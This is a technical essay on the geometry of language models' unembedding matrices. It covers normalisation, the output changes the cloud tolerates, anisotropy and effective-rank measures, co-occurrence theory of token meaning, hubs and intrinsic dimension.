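# Analysing the unembedding matrix of language models as a point cloud in high-dimensional space

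## What the unembedding matrix is and how its rows form a point cloud

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and single bytes, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Internally, the network works with vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The unembedding matrix is the last set of weights in the network, and it converts one such vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It is also called the output embedding or the language-modelling head (LM head).

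The unembedding matrix has one row per token. Each row has as many entries as the model's internal vector, so we can treat each row as the coordinates of a point and the matrix as a cloud of tens of thousands of points in a high-dimensional space. The cloud is fixed once training ends, and anyone can measure it from the published weights of an open model without running the model. Researchers have interpreted its shape as a map of token meanings, a consequence of the probability formula, a packing of directions, a by-product of training, and a limit on what the model can output. These interpretations conflict in places. Some of the conflict comes from measurements of features that don't affect the model's output, so we need to explain the mathematics of the last layer first.

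### From a hidden state to probabilities

V is the number of tokens, and d is the number of entries in the internal vector. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 for V and 768 to 8,192 for d. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still a standard model for this kind of work, has V = 50,257 and d = 768. Its unembedding matrix W therefore holds about 38.6 million numbers.

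Text enters the network through another matrix, the input embedding, which supplies a starting vector for each token. A stack of layers then updates that vector position by position. Call the vector that leaves the last layer x. Before it meets W it passes through a final normalisation, which removes its overall size. The common modern version, RMSNorm, comes from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) and divides x by its root mean square:

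$$h_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The numbers $g_i$ are the gain, one learned multiplier per coordinate. Without the gain, the normalised vector always has length √d, so it lies on a sphere. LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the average of the entries of x before dividing and adds a learned offset at the end. The original transformer used LayerNorm, and the Llama models use RMSNorm, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes. GPT-2 also uses LayerNorm.

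The result, h, is the hidden state. The score of token i, its logit, is the dot product of h with that token's row $w_i$, plus a bias $b_i$ if the model has one. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. In the notation of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly adapted:

$$z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

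Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the softmax denominator, so without biases $p_i/p_j = e^{(w_i-w_j)\cdot h}$. For a given $h$, the relative odds of two tokens depend only on the difference between their vectors.

Some models, including GPT-2, have tied weights, meaning they use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Others learn the two matrices separately, and in those models input embeddings are a poor substitute for unembedding rows. Guha compared each token's input embedding with its unembedding row in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. Many published measurements are of input embeddings, and they apply to the unembedding matrix only where the weights are tied. Tying also changes the cloud's shape through training. From here on, "token vector" means a row of W.

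### Four tokens in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows most of the important properties of the point cloud. It has a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, no bias, and the hidden state h = (1, 0.5).

| Token | Token vector | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.62 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| D | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.13 |

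Token A has the highest logit by a clear margin, even though D is closer to h in both distance (0.73, against 1.12 for A) and direction (a cosine of 0.95, against 0.89). D has a lower logit because its vector is short, and the dot product depends on length as well as direction. So even in two dimensions, the model does not work by moving to a place in the cloud and choosing the closest token.

The length of h also affects the probabilities. Doubling h to (2, 1) doubles every logit, which raises A's probability to 0.85 but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

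### Changes to the cloud that leave the outputs alone

Suppose we add the vector (10, −4) to all four token vectors. Each logit rises by (10, −4)·(1, 0.5) = 8, so the logits become 10, 9, 6.5 and 8.45. The softmax cancels the common factor e⁸, so the probabilities do not change. This holds for any added vector and any hidden state, so the position of the cloud relative to the origin, and therefore the average token vector, does not affect the output.

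Angles, however, are measured from the origin. A and B started at right angles. After the shift they are (12, −4) and (10, −2), with a cosine of 0.99. By cosine similarity, two unrelated tokens now look like near-synonyms, even though the model's predictions are unchanged because they do not depend on where the origin is. In a tied model, the same shift would also move the input embeddings and change what the first layer receives, so it is harmless only if one first makes a separate copy of the matrix for the output side.

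A second freedom concerns the coordinates themselves. Let A be any invertible d × d matrix (the letter is now a matrix, not the token). Replace every token vector $w$ by $Aw$ and every hidden state $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, the inverse transpose applied to it. The dot products do not move:

$$(Aw)\cdot(A^{-\top}h) = w^\top A^\top A^{-\top} h = w\cdot h$$

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), following earlier work by Park and others, states that the softmax distribution is the same for every choice of shift and invertible matrix. In the toy cloud, we can multiply the first coordinate of each token vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of h by 10. The token vectors become (20, 0), (0, 2), (−10, −1) and (3, 0.3), the hidden state becomes (0.1, 0.5), and the logits are still 2, 1, −1.5 and 0.45. But D, which was at 45 degrees to both A and B, is now within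 6 degrees of A.

The word embeddings of the 2010s have the same problem. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that the training objective determines the vectors only up to an invertible matrix, whereas only rotations and uniform scaling preserve the cosines that people used to evaluate them. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied regularised linear models, which they could solve exactly, and found that the cosine similarities in some of them are not unique. One can rescale each dimension in one set of embeddings, undo the rescaling in the other, and get different similarities from the same predictions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends preferring quantities that such changes do not affect.

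The final normalisation makes a large part of the geometry of W meaningful. Without it, most of that geometry, including angles, lengths and singular values, would be an artefact of an arbitrary coordinate system.

### What the final normalisation fixes

The gain has to go first, because it reintroduces exactly the freedom that Steck and colleagues described. One can halve $g_1$ and double the first column of W, and no logit changes. How much of a coordinate's weight sits in the gain and how much in the matrix is thus a matter of bookkeeping, and cosines computed from the published matrix depend on it. The remedy is to multiply the gain into the matrix. Define the folded token vectors and the bare normalised state as

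$$\tilde w_i = (g_1 w_{i1},\dots,g_d w_{id}), \qquad \hat h = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

so that $w_i\cdot h=\tilde w_i\cdot\hat h$. In the toy example, suppose the normalised state was (1, 1), which has the required length √2, and the gain was (1, 0.5). The folded cloud is then (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.15). The logits are as before, but the angle between A and D has shrunk from 45 degrees to about 27.

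Token vectors transformed by an invertible matrix $A$ require the hidden state $A^{-\top}\hat h$, which the network has to produce as the output of a normalisation. That output always lies on the sphere of radius √d, but a general invertible matrix maps the sphere to an ellipsoid, so no choice of earlier weights can produce the vectors that the transformed W would need. The exceptions are the orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), which map the sphere onto itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a model's weights an outsider can recover, relies on the same fact, that dividing a vector by its length commutes with orthogonal matrices but in general not with others.

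Engineers can still rotate a model's internal vectors without changing its outputs, and they use this to compress models. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the input embedding, the weights of every block and the LM head together leaves the outputs identical. They used rotations to align the internal vectors of real models with their directions of largest variance, then deleted the least important coordinates. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they removed up to a quarter of the parameters and kept 99 per cent of the original's accuracy on tasks given without examples. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same kind of rotation to store a model's numbers in four bits. Both methods require moving the normalisation layers' gain into the neighbouring weights first.

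So once the gain is folded in, the architecture has no preferred axis, but it does have a preferred inner product, meaning a rule for measuring lengths and angles, because normalization divides each hidden state by its length. This justifies measuring angles between token vectors. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes a related argument about embeddings in general, that confining the vectors to a sphere during training removes the rescaling freedom behind the result of Steck and colleagues. In a language model, the sphere constrains only the hidden states, and token vectors can have any length, but constraining one side of the dot product is enough to fix the coordinates of the other.

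In models like GPT-2, LayerNorm subtracts the average entry, so $\hat h$ is always orthogonal to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). One can therefore add any multiple of that vector to any folded row, with a different multiple for each token, without changing the logits. It makes sense to remove this component before measuring anything. LayerNorm also has a learned offset, which becomes a fixed bias for each token when multiplied by W.

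The preferred angles are well defined once a centre is chosen, but this does not show that they are meaningful. A centre is needed even after folding, because adding the same vector to every row still leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. The usual choice is the mean token vector. Weighting tokens by how often they occur gives another centre and somewhat different angles. Some researchers also use a different inner product, for instance by whitening, which rescales the cloud until its covariance is the identity matrix.

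Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state this reasoning as a rule. If two settings of the weights compute the same function but a quantity differs between them, that quantity describes the weights, not the function. They also consider the objection that training produced one particular matrix, so its geometry is a fact about the actual model. They accept this, but say that drawing a more general conclusion from such a fact requires showing that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. This seems the right standard for the mean of the cloud. The mean is a real property of the matrix, and one can ask how training produced it, but one cannot infer a property of the model's predictions from it.

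### How researchers measure the cloud's shape

The three standard numbers appear side by side in Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, who computed them for 108 small models that they had trained themselves. The first is the average cosine over all pairs of different tokens:

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

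A high average cosine usually indicates anisotropy, an uneven spread of the cloud over directions. For the toy cloud it is −0.17, and after the shift by (10, −4) it is 0.98. It rises because the shift lengthens m, the mean of the token vectors after each is scaled to length 1. The average cosine equals $(V\|m\|^2-1)/(V-1)$, which is approximately $\|m\|^2$ for a vocabulary of realistic size. It therefore measures how lopsided the cloud is around the origin, but the model's output probabilities don't depend on where the origin is.

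*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured the cosines between input embeddings in thirteen models and found averages from 0.02 for RoBERTa base to 0.53 for a version of DistilBERT, both text encoders. GPT-2 small averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs. GPT-2 ties its weights, so the same figure applies to its unembedding matrix, with the gain not folded in. Luisto interprets the positive averages as a sign that models encode a good deal of similarity between any two tokens. A common offset would explain them equally well. In GPT-2 this would require a mean vector m of length 0.52, and adding the same offset to every unembedding row doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

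The second number is the effective rank. Any matrix has a list of singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which say how far it stretches space along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their total to get shares $p_k$, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

For a matrix with two singular values, the effective rank is 2 if they are equal and 1 if one of them is zero. Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.562 and an effective rank of about 1.75. The effective rank is therefore a graded count of the directions the cloud uses. Kulkarni and colleagues also divide it by its largest possible value, the smaller of V and d, to put models of different widths on the same scale, so comparing results across papers requires knowing which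 version each one reports. The toy cloud has an effective rank of 1.99, which falls to 1.36 after the shift because the common offset makes one direction dominate.

The third is the isotropy score that Arora and others proposed for word vectors in 2016. For a unit vector c, let Z(c) be the sum of $e^{c\cdot w_i}$ over all tokens. This is the denominator of the softmax when the hidden state is c, a quantity that physicists call a partition function. If the cloud looked the same from every side, Z would hardly depend on c, and the score compares the extremes:

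$$I(W)=\frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}$$

A value of 1 means a perfectly even spread. Checking all directions is impractical, so people usually check only the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the cloud's principal directions from the origin. Eigenvectors have no inherent sign, but Z(c) and Z(−c) differ, so the exact score is somewhat unreliable in practice. For the toy cloud, it is 0.64 or 0.83 depending on which sign the software returns, and 0.53 if one tries both.

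A rather different object is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the token vectors with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the plane it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For the toy cloud it is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and D lies inside: it equals 0.325 A + 0.325 B + 0.35 C. Neither a shift nor an invertible matrix can change those weights, so the statement that D is inside the hull needs no choice of centre or inner product. Few other descriptions of the cloud are this robust. Yao and colleagues sorted the common measures of internal representations by the changes that they survive, and most of the same sorting applies to W:

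| Quantity | Shift of all rows | Rotation | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being inside the convex hull | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Exact rank, after centring | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Distance between two tokens | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Cosine and effective rank, after centring | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Cosine and effective rank, uncentred | changes | unchanged | changes |
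| Isotropy score, uncentred | changes | unchanged | changes |

Most published values of the average cosine and the effective rank are uncentred.

### Two habits of high-dimensional space

Even a quantity that passes these tests can mislead, because intuition from two or three dimensions fails in 768. In the plane, two random directions are equally likely to form any angle, but in high dimensions they are usually nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. (Luisto calls 1/√d the expected cosine, but it is the standard deviation.) For GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.036, so about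 two-thirds of random pairs lie within roughly 2 degrees of a right angle. At d = 4,096 it is 0.016.

Near-orthogonality between two unrelated tokens is therefore not informative, because chance alone would produce it. Chance also produces some similarity. Among 50,257 random directions in 768 dimensions, each direction has about 50,000 possible neighbours, and the nearest would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. In a model of that size, a nearest neighbour at 0.15 is thus what chance would produce, though the same cosine for a pair chosen in advance would be four standard deviations above zero.

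Distances behave just as oddly. Suppose that the token vectors scatter around a centre μ as a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every coordinate, and measure their distances from some fixed point q. The squared distance averages

$$\|\mu-q\|^2 + d\,s^2$$

The second term is a sum of d random contributions, and with hundreds or thousands of them the fluctuations largely cancel. The scatter around μ is also nearly orthogonal to the line from q to μ, as random directions are in high dimensions, so it adds very little variation along that line. Almost all points therefore lie at nearly the same distance from q, within a band whose relative width is on the order of 1/√d. Since q was arbitrary, a Gaussian cloud looks like a thin shell from any point, including its centre and the origin.

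A well-known observation about GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI with 4,096 dimensions, turned out to be an example of this. The online post *Mapping the semantic void* reported that the model's input embeddings lie in a tight shell of radius about 2 around the origin. Their centroid is 1.718 away from the origin, and they also lie in a second shell, of radius about 1, around that centroid. The post interpreted the intersection of the two shells as a ring-shaped region that the tokens inhabit. Commenters replied that a single Gaussian blob centred away from the origin gives the same two histograms of distances, and one of them generated such a blob in 1,000 dimensions to demonstrate it. The radii fit this explanation, since the origin, the centroid and a typical token would form a triangle with a nearly right angle at the centroid, and 1.718² + 1² is 3.95, close to 2².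 The author agreed and added a note that the cloud is contained in infinitely many such shells.

Some of the measured results still hold after the correction. One commenter pointed out that the average of many random vectors should be far shorter than the vectors themselves, so the centroid's distance of 1.718 from the origin needs an explanation. The inner shell is also thicker than a Gaussian with equal spread in all 4,096 directions would produce. About 97 per cent of the tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, with some 500 further out and 1,000 further in. At that radius, the Gaussian would have a standard deviation of only 0.011 and would put practically every point between 0.96 and 1.04. The real cloud must be wider in some directions than in others, or made up of tokens with different amounts of scatter. A few tokens are also as close as 0.06 to the centroid, where such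 a Gaussian would never place a point.

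## The view that the cloud is a map of token meaning

GPT-J's cloud is uneven, so something in training must have determined where each token vector went. The oldest explanation is that tokens writers use in similar ways have similar meanings and end up with nearby vectors, so one can read the cloud as a map of token meaning.

Lists of nearest neighbours make this view easy to believe. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) gives such lists for GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 with d = 1,024. The nearest neighbours of "Nissan" include Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota and Honda. "Police" has cops, Officers and NYPD nearby, and "2018" has other years. GPT-2 ties its weights, so these lists describe its unembedding matrix as well as its input embeddings.

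The softmax formula gives a reason to expect this. Suppose two tokens in a model without biases were used identically, so that they had the same probability in every context. Their odds would always be 1, so $(w_i-w_j)\cdot h$ would be zero for every hidden state $h$. If the hidden states span all d dimensions, $w_i$ and $w_j$ must be equal. If the tokens are used similarly but not identically, $w_i-w_j$ must have small dot products with the hidden states that the model produces. The two vectors are then usually close together, although they can be far apart in a direction along which those hidden states hardly vary.

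### From word counts to the unembedding matrix

Researchers built maps of this kind long before large language models. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trace the history in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. Latent semantic analysis, from 1990, took a table of which words occur in which documents and extracted its singular vectors. Word2vec, published by Mikolov and others in 2013, trained word vectors to predict nearby words and became famous for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that the two approaches are closely related, because word2vec's training implicitly factorises a matrix of co-occurrence statistics.

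Zhao and others extended this result to next-token prediction in 2024, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis use it to explain where concepts come from. They start by listing every distinct context in the training text and recording which tokens ever follow it. This gives a support matrix S, with one row per token and one column per context, whose entries are 1 if the token follows the context at least once and 0 otherwise. Here is a small example with four tokens and four contexts:

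| | She fed the | The vet examined the | He watered the | There was only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| roses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Next they subtract each column's average, which is 0.5 in all four columns, so every 1 becomes 0.5 and every 0 becomes −0.5. Call the centred matrix S̃. Its singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength, has only two terms:

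$$\tilde S=\sqrt3\,u_1v_1^\top+1\cdot u_2v_2^\top,\qquad u_1=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad u_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$$

The entries of $u_1$ and $u_2$ follow the order of the rows. Those of $u_1$ separate animals from plants, and those of $u_2$ separate singular from plural. Both distinctions come from the pattern of ones and zeros, not from labels on the tokens.

The link to W comes from the training loss. The loss keeps falling as tokens that never follow a context approach probability zero there, and softmax reaches zero only if the gap between logits grows without limit. So the logits keep growing, and the part that grows depends only on S, that is, on whether a token ever follows a context and not on how often. The theory also assumes a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the vectors, which splits each singular value evenly between the tokens and the contexts. If the decomposition of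 S̃ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the direction in which W grows is approximately

$$W\propto U\,\Sigma^{1/2}R$$

where R is an arbitrary rotation. The "approximately" covers a gap in the proof. The exact result concerns a different matrix, and S̃ stands in for it. The substitution has a proof only in symmetric cases, with experiments supporting it elsewhere.

In the example, this puts "dog" at (0.66, 0.5), "dogs" at (0.66, −0.5), "rose" at (−0.66, 0.5) and "roses" at (−0.66, −0.5). The cosine of "dog" with "dogs" is 0.27, and with "rose" it is −0.27. "Dog" is closer to "dogs" because three contexts separate animals from plants and only one separates singular from plural. If we deleted two of those three, both cosines would be zero. The distances therefore depend on how many contexts separate each pair of categories, so a corpus about gardening would give a different map from one about grammar.

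The singular values also determine the order in which the model learns the patterns. With a squared-error loss and small initial weights, each pattern appears rather suddenly, after a time inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, number would take about 1.7 times as long to appear as the split between animals and plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms. It distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and learned finer categories such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th.

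### How well the theory fits real models

The directions in the example are unusually easy to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied subsets of two real corpora, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts each, and found that individual singular directions mostly had no readable meaning. They got clearer results by combining the five to seven strongest directions and grouping tokens that had the same pattern of positive and negative signs across them. Some of the groups were past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months or numbers. Many other sign patterns gave no coherent group, so part of the result depends on a human reader picking out the coherent ones.

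It is less clear whether the theory describes a model like GPT-2, because the theory assumes that d is at least as large as V, and in GPT-2 small V is about 65 times d. The authors conjecture that a narrower model keeps the d strongest patterns, and they have preliminary support from a synthetic dataset with squared-error loss. They also ran their sign test on GPT-2, where it picked out readable groups. But they used the singular vectors of W itself, because S̃ would have taken too much compute to calculate for GPT-2's training text, so the result doesn't show that W is a factor of S̃.

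Long contexts are also a problem, because most stretches of a dozen words occur only once in a corpus, so their columns in S contain a single 1. If every column were like that, no two tokens would share a context, and S would contain no information about meaning. With equal counts, all the singular values would be the same, and with unequal counts, the directions would mainly separate common tokens from rare ones. The paper's answer is that every long context also supplies its shorter openings as contexts, and those do recur. Its experiments used frequent contexts of two to six tokens. This answer helps but seems incomplete. The theory lets each context have any hidden state, whereas a real network computes similar hidden states for similar contexts, which is probably how unique contexts contribute to the map. The role of the transformer's architecture is still an open question.

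### Number tokens

Numbers are a good test because we know in advance what the map should look like. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) trained small networks to add a number between 101 and 140 to two numbers between 11 and 20. Each number was a separate token, so the networks had no access to its digits. The token vectors in W were still in numerical order, and the cosine between two vectors fell as the gap between their numbers grew. When the sums wrapped around, as hours do on a clock, the token vectors formed a ring, with the largest answers next to the smallest.

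The explanation is again shared contexts. For a linear network, Yao and Xu derive how training moves the unembedding row of an answer ν, leaving aside a term for the network's own predictions:

$$\frac{dw_\nu}{dt}\approx L\,r_\nu\,E\,\varphi_\nu$$

Here L is the length of the input, $r_\nu$ is the share of examples whose answer is ν, E holds the input embeddings, and $\varphi_\nu$ lists how likely each input token is to be present when the answer is ν. Two answers with similar lists get pushed in similar directions. In the plain addition task, the first number can be anything from 110 to 128 when the answer is 150, and anything from 111 to 129 when the answer is 151. These two answers therefore share 18 of their 19 possible first numbers, while 150 and 170 share none.

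The linear network couldn't learn the wrap-around task, but its token vectors still formed the ring. So a correct map of the numbers doesn't prove that a model can calculate with them. The order is a property of the data, and W reflects it whether or not the rest of the network can use it.

The input embeddings behaved differently in the same wrap-around task. The linear network's embeddings for the numbers 11 to 20 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only a network with a nonlinear layer put them in order.

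For language models, Yao and Xu used a cruder statistic, the distribution of the token immediately before a given one. They trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of the Pile, a large open corpus, and compared the cosines between rows of W with the cosines between these distributions. They take the correlation as a sign that these statistics shape W. They compared the input embeddings with the distribution of the next token instead, and there the agreement was strongest among the most similar pairs of tokens. In the released Qwen2.5-3B, which ties its weights, the vectors for the digits 0 to 9 are in numerical order, and so are the statistics from a sample of general text. Yao and Xu warn that this may not hold for every open model. Their derivation also leaves out attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens.

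### Similar clouds in different models

If shared contexts determine the positions, models trained on similar text should have similar clouds. Each model has its own axes and often its own width, so Lee and colleagues compared angles rather than coordinates. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model, computed the cosine between every pair, and correlated one model's nearly 200 million cosines with another's.

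They did this within three families whose members share a tokenizer: four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models. Most pairs in the first two families correlated strongly, and Llama 3 models correlated almost perfectly with their instruction-tuned versions. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations, which the authors can't explain.

The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output matrices. Their unembedding matrices agreed strongly with those of the other Llama models, but their input embeddings did not. Lee and colleagues do not identify the reason. One possibility is that the statistics of the text constrain the rows of W directly, because those rows feed straight into the softmax, while later layers can compensate for almost any arrangement of the input embeddings.

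Yao, Li and Liu set recurrence across training runs as the standard for drawing general conclusions from one matrix, and W partly meets it. But Lee and colleagues don't know what text each model was trained on, and assume a large overlap within each family. Tokens would have similar spelling, frequency and meaning in models that share training text and a tokenizer, so similarity between the models' clouds doesn't by itself show which of these the cloud reflects.

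The agreement also holds at close range. Lee and colleagues approximated each token vector by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, choosing the weights $a_{ij}$ to minimise

$$\Big\|w_i-\sum_{j} a_{ij}w_j\Big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

Because the weights sum to one, they don't change when the cloud is shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled, provided the neighbours stay the same. For most tokens, two models in the same family gave very similar weights. For some tokens, the weights had no similarity at all. The authors suspect that these are glitch tokens, whose vectors may still be close to their random starting values.

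They then fitted a linear map from one model's unembedding matrix to another's and applied it to steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Vectors mapped this way from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models mostly shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's behaviour much as its own vectors did. This is better evidence than any list of neighbours because it connects the clouds' shared shape to the models' behaviour.

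### Intrinsic dimension

A map of meaning might have fewer dimensions in some regions than in others. Years, for example, differ from each other in fewer ways than verbs do. To measure this, Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token and counted how many principal components they needed to account for 95 per cent of the neighbours' variance. They call this count the token's intrinsic dimension. Some of their values for GPT-2 medium are:

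| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| But | 569 | BUT, theless, Yet, However |
| East | 596 | east, Eastern, West, South |
| (random vector) | 605 | ranch, aval, neighb, Station |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Medic, Drug, Doctors |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng, theless |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces, atial |
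| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, theless |

Tokens with a low intrinsic dimension tend to have coherent neighbours, with the random vector's intrinsic dimension as the rough boundary. Exceptions include "Pharma", which is above the boundary but has sensible neighbours, and "But", which is well below it but has a fragment like "theless" among its neighbours. The pattern is promising, but coherence was judged by reading the lists of neighbours and still needs to be measured.

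Their second conclusion, that the token vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface, doesn't follow. When they applied the same procedure to a Gaussian cloud with no structure, they got 611. With 1,200 points in about as many dimensions, a few hundred components will always account for most of the variance. The values for real tokens fall on both sides of 611, so a value of 508 indicates more concentration than chance but reveals little about the true number of dimensions. They caution that only the relative values matter, since the absolute ones depend on the number of neighbours and the threshold.

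### Spelling and opposites

The lower half of the table suggests that nearby tokens don't always have similar meanings. The neighbours of "acial" share letters with it but not a meaning. Other tokens in the same data show the same pattern, with "Z" near "ze", "zag" and "zipper", and "GN" near "gn", "GV" and "GW". In GPT-2 small, the second and third singular directions of W separate tokens that begin with a space from those that don't, which is not a difference in meaning.

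A leading space does, however, affect how a token is used. Tokens with one start a new word, while those without one usually continue the current word. The tokens "acial", "acebook" and "aces" are unrelated in meaning, but all three can follow a capital F. The co-occurrence theory therefore predicts that they will be neighbours, just as it predicts that Toyota will be near Nissan. The objection refutes the claim that the cloud maps meaning, but not the claim that it maps which tokens can fill the same position in a text. For whole words, similar meaning and similar use often go together.

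Words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted the whole-word input embeddings of eleven models into 40 clusters each and looked up 231 pairs of antonyms. Pairs in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, and pairs in different clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50. By comparison, the average for all pairs of embeddings in GPT-2 small is 0.27. Nine of the eleven models are text encoders, so only the results for the two GPT-2 models are relevant to the unembedding matrix.

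The reply is that "hot" and "cold" fit most of the same sentences, so their vectors ought to be close. A model can still distinguish them by the difference between those vectors. If the vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.7, the difference is 77 per cent as long as either one. Korun goes further and proposes that antonyms within a cluster differ along a common axis of polarity, whose span is about as large as the cluster's radius. That span isn't strong evidence for such an axis, because two unrelated tokens at that radius, in nearly perpendicular directions from the cluster's centre, are about 1.4 radii apart.

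The clusters need the same caution. Korun reports that in all eleven models, tokens are significantly more similar to the centre of their own cluster than to the average of the other centres. But the k-means algorithm made the clusters by assigning each token to the nearest centre, so even a shapeless cloud would pass this test. Comparing tokens with other tokens in their cluster is more informative, and that effect was weaker and often not significant. The readable groups from the sign patterns and the neighbour lists are better evidence that the cloud has regions.

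### Tokens that are everyone's neighbour

In the table above, "theless" is a neighbour of "But", "conspiring" and "oit". This is typical of a hub, a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs are common in high-dimensional data, and simple geometry can produce them. If typical tokens lie at distance 1 from the centre of the cloud, in nearly perpendicular directions, two of them are about 1.41 apart, but a token at the centre is only 1 away from each. The central token is therefore closer to a typical token than any real neighbour whose cosine with that token, measured from the centre, is below 0.5. A few of GPT-J's input embeddings fit this description, lying within 0.06 of the centroid.

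Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in the unembedding matrices of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found each token's ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance and counted how many of these lists each token appeared on. The average count is ten by construction, and they called a token a hub if its count reached 100. Each model had between 92 and 219 hubs. The largest hub in Llama 3 was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 tokens, more than half of the vocabulary, and the largest in OPT was among those of nearly every token in OPT's vocabulary.

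These hubs are mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, placeholder words and strings of block characters. Dividing each vector by its length before measuring distance helps in some models. It reduced the number of hubs in OLMo from 182 to 2, but Llama 3 still had 157. A token's published neighbours may therefore include tokens listed only because they are near everything, and the paper recommends correcting for hubs before comparing rows of W.

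The junk hubs probably don't harm the model, because it compares token vectors only with hidden states, never with each other. Nielsen and colleagues repeated their count with contexts in place of tokens, taking the ten most probable next tokens as each context's neighbours. They found around 500 hubs per model, which were common tokens like "the", "and" and the comma. When Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI, predicted a hub on text from the Pile, it was right 39 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for other tokens. The junk hubs are therefore a result of how researchers measure the cloud, and they are stronger evidence against neighbour lists than against the map itself.

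### Whether the cloud is a smooth surface

Much work on embeddings assumes that the token vectors lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface like a geographical map, curled up inside the larger space. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the input embeddings of GPT-2, Pythia and two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Llemma. Only GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so only its result covers an unembedding matrix.

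Their test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. The count grows as r² on a flat sheet, as r³ in a solid, and as $r^D$ on a smooth surface of dimension D, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope D. A significant change of slope is evidence against a gently curved manifold at that token. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows, as it would for a sheet with some thickness. Only a rise in slope is evidence against this hypothesis.

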